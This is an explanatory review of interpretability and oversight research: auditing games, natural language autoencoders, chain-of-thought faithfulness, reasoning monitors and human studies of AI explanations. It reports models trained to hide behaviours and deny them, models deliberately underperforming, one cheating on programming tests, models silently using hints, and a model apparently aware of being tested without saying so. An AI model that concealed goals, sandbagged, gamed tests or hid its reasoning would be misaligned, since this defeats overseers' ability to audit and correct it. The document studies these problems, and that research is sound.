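In an auditing game, investigators try to find a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. SAEs had looked impressive in that game, but Marks, who helped run it, says searching the training data by meaning later proved a good alternative. In a second game, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

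AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so researchers can repeat the game with different tools. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was then trained not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

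With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool had a second language model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0%. The five tools that read or altered activations helped on the easiest group of models, averaging 46.9% success against 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with stronger training against confession, these tools lowered success by about 4 points. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

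SAEs clearly helped on only one model, which was trained to criticise AI regulation. They showed the agent features about AI governance, which it then asked about, and the number of successful runs rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. Several other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they implied.

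The comparison between internal and external tools was not entirely equal, because the best external tools used a second model that wrote varied prompts and could take hints from the agent. The SAE tool read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts. Without a second model, the external tools did no better than conversation, so similar help might improve the internal tools too.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for what a model reveals when asked. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules about ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the agent's accuracy with different kinds of extra information, and the accuracy of a simple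 program that looks for short decision trees consistent with the same ten decisions.

| Extra information | Models with no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
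| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, using the decision-tree program | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, relevance patching added about 4 to 5 points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. These last two tools relied on dictionaries trained before the models learned their rules, so they may have lacked features for those rules.

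The decision-tree program is a stronger baseline than the agent without tools. It came within 0.2 to 3.1 points of relevance patching without access to the model's internals, although it had the advantage of being given the form of the rules. Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in finding which facts mattered. On models that gave no explanation, it scored 78% on a combined measure of precision and recall for this task, compared with 68% for the program and 62% for the agent without tools.

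### Behaviours that nobody planted

Behaviours that researchers train into a model may be unusually easy to find by examining the model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied odd behaviours that arose naturally. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

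They used thousands of such experiments to build a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model tested. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings.

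Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with auditing games. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret often leaves a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, and the hard part is connecting it to the behaviour. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour. But among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

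The test excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model comes close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. Anyone with access to the model could also edit the prompt and observe the result. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for instance in judging whether a model behaved well only because it detected a test without mentioning it. Their failure on easier cases is a reason to doubt that they would work there, but it isn't direct evidence that they would fail.

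Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether the tools had been shown to help generate hypotheses. They described the behaviours from four published case studies of natural language autoencoders to Claude Opus, leaving out the causes, and it could guess the cause in each case. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier than it was for the original investigators.

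## Explanations in words: accuracy and cost

Explanations in plain language are easy to read, but even a fluent one may be false. Labels for SAE features are often too broad. Descriptions that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or similar system generates from an activation contain invented details. A model's own account of its reasoning, written before or after it answers, may leave out whatever determined the answer.

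### Feature labels that are too broad

In their 2024 work on scaling SAEs, Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score on a common automated test, although the feature does not respond to the word in general. Two measures separate the label's strength from its fault:

recall = share of the feature's activations that the label predicts

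precision = share of the label's predictions on which the feature is active

Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "can't", which happens in 100 of the 1,000 uses of "stop" in a collection of texts. The label "stop" covers every activation, so its recall is 100%. But the feature is active on only 100 of the 1,000 uses of "stop", so the label's precision is 10%.

In the automated test, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's strength on each token of some sample texts, and its predictions are compared with the real values. Evaluators usually choose texts that strongly activate the feature and add some random ones. Nearly every "stop" in the strongly activating texts follows "don't" or "can't", and the random texts rarely contain the word at all. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, ten random passages of 64 tokens have a 6% chance of including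 it. The test therefore rewards recall and almost never includes a case where the label fails.

Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Evaluators can expose it by adding near misses, such as "the bus stop", which fit the label but should not activate the feature. A label that passes this test may still describe something that only co-occurs with the feature's real trigger, and then fail on new data. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers who first automated labelling also gave this warning.

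### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

An NLA replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

1. They ran the target model on a large body of text and saved activations from one layer, usually two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 read the text up to each saved activation and listed the four or five things that a model would most need for predicting what comes next.
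3. They trained one copy of the target model, the verbaliser, to write such a list from the activation alone. The activation takes the place of one word in a fixed prompt.
4. They trained a second copy, the reconstructor, to turn the list back into the activation. This copy has only the layers up to the chosen one.
5. They then trained both copies together, without the lists. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns it into an estimate ĥ. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

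This reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs that skipped steps 2 to 4, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers added those steps and also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style it had learned in them.

Initial training gave an explained variance of 30 to 40%, and joint training raised it to between 60 and 80% for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA had the lowest explained variance but did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contain known information, such as a user's occupation. The target models differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about what explained variance measures.

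An NLA can also have a high average score even if its descriptions lack detail. If it leaves 30% of the variance unexplained across varied web text, and two versions of a maths problem differ by less than that, the score is not evidence that its descriptions distinguish the two.

### False statements and running costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false statements about the input text "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat through training. Statements about a passage's theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details. Most false statements were at least related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records wrongly said that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals.

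Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation.

Statements about the model's internal state are harder to check than statements about the input. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned it in its visible output. The rate was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations. This measure generally changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic or steered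 the model towards or away from a representation of being tested.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they do not think the evidence shows a belief, because a state that represented artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes the same way. The percentages also depend on how many descriptions are sampled, since a response counted as "aware" if any of 50 descriptions indicated awareness. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of responses would be counted as aware by chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

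For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that about the longest transcript that is practical to describe this way.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the computation needed by averaging activations over as many as 256 neighbouring tokens before describing them. Whether this works depends on how many tokens the information spans. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word appeared mostly in descriptions of a single position, and averaging diluted it. When a model invented a fact because its tool was broken, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging over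 a window of about the passage's length made them easier to find.

Descriptions that took less compute to produce would still have other limits. An ordinary NLA reads one layer and does not describe the steps the model took to reach its answer. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. A model may also be unable to put some information into words.

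### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that the training signal can reward false explanations. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, and a false sentence can supply it. If the verbaliser mentioned a particular king whenever a text was about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn that the king's name indicates that topic, whether or not the text mentioned him.

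*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment that supports this objection. An NLA initially trained to make implausible claims reached an explained variance of 68%, compared with 70% for a standard NLA.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a test for such conventions. The evaluator changes one statement in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If changing a false statement makes the reconstruction worse, the evaluator repeats the test with an independent reconstructor. A statement that helps only the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser is part of a private code between the two.

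Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the descriptions, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. That test can detect codes that depend on word choice, but it would miss a code made up of false statements, because a good translation preserves them.

To make the descriptions more accurate, Bazzani and Mossing added a language-model judge that rewarded correct statements and penalised false ones. Using the judge for only the last 50 rounds of training substantially improved accuracy with little loss on most other tests, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague. For a passage about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the version trained with the judge throughout mentioned a "likely university setting". An evaluation that counts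 only errors would score the vaguer description higher, even though it contains less information.

Longer training does not reliably improve descriptions. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's main tests improved during the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, reconstruction continued to improve, but descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how a model might have solved a maths problem. A developer who stops training when reconstruction peaks may have passed the most useful version.

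### Can a describer without the activations do as well?

A description might be accurate only because it repeats the input or draws on the describer's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes, with a model given the input text but no activations. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained model's prompt. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country named in the text, and the table shows the share answered correctly.

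| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues reconstructed the input from the activations and gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary model, which did about as well as LIT on most tasks. They also tested describers that knew facts the target model did not, and these often answered from their own knowledge, misrepresenting what the target knew.

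This work predates NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their five tests too. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for facts that the target model could not easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book from documents that did not state the answer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents.

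Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might learn little from the NLA. The descriptions also had an advantage in the comparison, because Qwen received eight of them for each of several positions, and the verbaliser that produced them had trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fairer control would train another copy of Qwen on the same summaries and have it describe the text without activations.

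The best evidence that NLA descriptions depend on the activations comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Three models were fine-tuned from the same base to hint at different secret words, then given identical text. The NLA gave a different answer for each model, so it could not have been copying the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) likewise recovered most secret words by describing the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

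Fine-tuning of this kind may leave unusually clear traces, and NLAs did not help predict the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied. They point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. Without one, it is hard to know how much an NLA added. A statement such as "the model viewed the bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained if it had not viewed the bypass that way. The researchers treat such causal claims as only suggestive until an experiment tests them.

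Other describers also miss a lot. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports an AUC of only 0.55 for an activation oracle predicting which of two answers a model was about to give. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a short text describers could recover from its last activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, an activation oracle scored 0.38 for the gist and 0.47 for details, while a new method that first rebuilds the text scored 0.63 and 0.62. But the model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards, and 37% of the new method's outputs were highly repetitive, with repetitions making up at least half of their four-token sequences.

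### Hint tests of a model's stated reasoning

The usual test of a model's own account plants a known cause in the prompt:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert chose it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

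Some switches happen by chance. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to any other option, and n the number of options. If chance switches are spread evenly, the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused is

1 − q / ((n − 2)p).

With four options, p = 30% and q = 6%, this is 90%. If the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 18% of all switches to the hinted option, the corrected rate would be 18/90, or 20%.

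In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 misleading cues, such as example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%, yet only one of the 426 explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue. Models trained to reason at length did better but still left out most hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

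Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested explanations that small open models gave after answering. Adding a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. Three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases when explaining their answers, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. These rates are not directly comparable with those for Claude and DeepSeek, whose reasoning came before the answer.

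A low rate means that readers cannot rely on the text to reveal such influences, but the hint may still have helped produce the explanation, since a model can use information without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for a link between the hint and the explanation, and found a direction that encoded the hint and affected the explanation when altered. But a direction fitted to scrambled hint labels had 61 to 76% as much effect, so most of the apparent evidence did not depend on which option the hint named.

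Even if models mentioned hints at a high rate, that would not show that their written reasoning is generally accurate, because hints are a narrow and artificial kind of influence. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for SAE features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Deleting these shared features usually lowered the probability of the direct answer much more than deleting random ones, but the written reasoning did not always mention the concepts that affected the answer.

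Training can improve models' reports about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. Both became substantially better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training included no hint tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, so such reasoning may become less informative as models improve.

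### What checkable and monitorable reasoning costs

Training a model to write solutions that others can check may make it less accurate. The loss, sometimes called a legibility tax, is

accuracy after training for correct answers alone − accuracy after training for correct and checkable answers.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. A strong model (the prover) wrote solutions, and a much weaker model (the verifier) learned to judge whether they were correct. In some rounds, training rewarded the prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In others, it rewarded the prover for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which taught the verifier to spot subtle errors.

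The resulting solutions were easier for people to check, but the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. For example, if training for correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, this method would raise it to about 70%, which is 10 points lower. The result comes from one method tested on easy problems with known answers, so the ratio may differ for other methods and problems.

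Developers can also get readable reasoning by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well a second model, the monitor, could detect particular behaviours by reading a model's reasoning. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of cases it caught by the share of harmless cases it correctly passed. A monitor that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

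Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning revealed more, but it used more computation in total. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation the monitorability tax. Since the computation for each token is roughly proportional to a model's size, the cost relative to the larger model is approximately

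(size of smaller model / size of larger model) × (tokens from smaller model / tokens from larger model).

A model one fifth the size that writes ten times as many tokens would therefore need twice the computation. It would probably also take longer to answer, because models write tokens one after another. A developer cannot use the smaller model for tasks that it is unable to do however many tokens it writes.

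## Do explanations help people?

Developers often justify explanations by saying that they help people use a model well. To test this, researchers give people a task with and without an explanation and compare the results. Even an accurate explanation can fail to help, because people may misread it, ignore it or take it as a reason to stop checking the model's output.

### How the studies work

In a prediction study, participants see an input and guess what the model will output, which tests how well they understand its behavior. In an advice study, participants see the model's answer before giving their own, and researchers record how often they accept right and wrong advice. In a fault-finding study, participants look for errors in the model's reasoning or judge whether the model is fit for use, as in Adebayo and colleagues' work on dog-breed classifiers that relied on planted cues.

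A study of whether explanations make advice more useful needs a group that receives the advice without the explanation. If researchers only compare explained advice with no help, most of any improvement may come from the advice. They should also assign people to groups at random. If the same people work first without the explanation and then with it, some of the gain may come from practice.

### Why trust is a poor measure of success

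Many studies ask participants how much they trust the model. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But trust ratings would also rise if an explanation persuaded people to trust a faulty model. The ratings in Panousis and Marcos's study of concept bottlenecks have the same weakness.

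How people use the advice is more informative. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* defines overreliance as accepting faulty advice despite contrary evidence, and underreliance as rejecting useful advice without adequate reason. Reliance is appropriate if it rises and falls with the quality of the advice. More trust can reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the system more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at resisting its mistakes.

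### When do a person and a model beat the model alone?

Suppose a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model answers 80% correctly. If the person accepts a share a of the model's right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

team accuracy = 0.80a + 0.20(1 − b).

A person who ignores the model, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, will agree with 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The formula then gives 70%, as it should. The table shows other possibilities.

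| How the person uses the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Uses judgement, without an explanation | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Sees an explanation that is merely persuasive | 95% | 85% | 79% |
| Sees an explanation that exposes errors | 85% | 20% | 84% |

The persuasive explanation raises the team's accuracy from 76% to 79%, so a study that compared people with and without it would report a success. But the person is accepting more advice, both right and wrong, and the team still does worse than the model alone, which is right 80% of the time. Because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong, the team can beat it only if the person rejects wrong advice at more than four times the rate of right advice. An explanation can help by exposing wrong answers or by making right ones more convincing,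 but the team can't exceed 80% if the person accepts every wrong answer.

### Do people decide better with a transparent model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Both versions of the model predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

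People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions. The test statistics from the first experiment imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations. But people who saw the formula followed the predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. They did report more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

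Seeing the formula also made one kind of error harder to correct. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who did not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, which used lower prices.

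In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, participants again saw the model first and the difference returned, but a warning that the apartment was unusual largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. They suggest asking users for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases and hiding the formula until they ask for it. The participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar model, so professionals who use the same model every day might respond differently.

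### Explanations compared with confidence scores

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found the same pattern that the table shows for the persuasive explanation. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% when the model gave them advice with explanations, but the model alone reached 87%.

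Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the answer. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

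On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the model was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's answers and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. That difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation and is not statistically significant. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

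Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong there, people's accuracy was 5% higher with explanations than with the model's confidence alone. People could easily spot most of these errors, which may have taught them to rely on the model less.

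Bansal and colleagues also gave people arguments for both answers when the model's confidence was low. People then accepted uncertain advice less often, but doubting an answer only helps if they can work out a better one, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies?

The most recent large meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 33 studies of classification tasks. AI advice with an explanation improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 6 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be roughly half a percentage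 point.

Even this average may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that score input features, show similar examples or describe what would change the answer. The average could still include particular tasks on which explanations are useful, and it doesn't measure benefits such as faster decisions or learning that lasts after the study.

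### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such reasons on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions after seeing a model's answers, which were right for half of the questions. The model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

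| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, but people would have done better, at 50%, by accepting every answer. Sources helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants accepted wrong answers so readily. The percentages may therefore not apply to everyday questions.

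Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that exposed the error. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put less than half of them there. People accepted wrong answers with such contradictions less often than wrong answers with no explanation. Because there were only three such explanations, other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

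### Do experts benefit more?

Experts may be more likely to notice a faulty argument because they know more about the subject. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without help, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older model. The advice was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

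Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is one of the clearest positive results with expert users, but the explanation may not have caused all of the gain, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that adjusted for this, but it had no significant benefit on the cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format.

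Step-by-step arguments also did not make the radiologists better at rejecting errors. The radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with an argument, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw a single diagnosis. They did worse with the ranked list, accepting its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

Results with other medical experts are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The map added no significant benefit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), another review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations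 and rejecting incorrect ones. It also cites cases of overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

### What distinguishes the positive results?

An explanation helps people only if it tells them something useful that they did not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments with this in mind. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations contained little information that people had not already used. Researchers can check for this problem in advance by studying how people do the task without explanations.

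People also have to be able to check the answer at a reasonable cost. Suppose the advice is wrong with probability p, a check catches a share d of the errors, and catching one saves B minutes of later work. Checking is worthwhile if it takes less than

p × d × B minutes.

If 20% of the advice is wrong, a check catches 75% of the errors, and each error would take 10 minutes to fix, then checking a piece of advice saves time on average only if it takes less than 1.5 minutes. A user would save time with a 30-second look at a link, but not by reading an argument for three minutes.

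Some explanations make a model's answer much easier to check. If the answer is that 8,051 is not a prime number, a user might need a long time to confirm it. If the explanation includes 83 × 97 = 8,051, the user only has to do one multiplication. Highlighting words in a review does not help in this way, because the user still has to read the review to check the model's classification.

More visible structure does not always make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats and planted a single error in some of them. The most popular format, chosen by 26%, presented a plan before carrying it out. With this format, participants located 57.1% of the errors, compared with 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They also wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of correct solutions,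 compared with 7.7%, but those figures are consistent with 5 and 2 false alarms out of 26, too few to be sure of a difference.

Long reasoning can make checking impractical. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in language models' reasoning complained that it was too long and repetitive, and they had to search the web to verify individual steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checking AI agents' work accepted some wrong results because the process looked reasonable or the agent had supplied evidence. The design that gave the most accurate judgements also took the most time. Evaluators should report how long people spend on each decision as well as how often they are right, since busy users may skip a check that worked well in a study.
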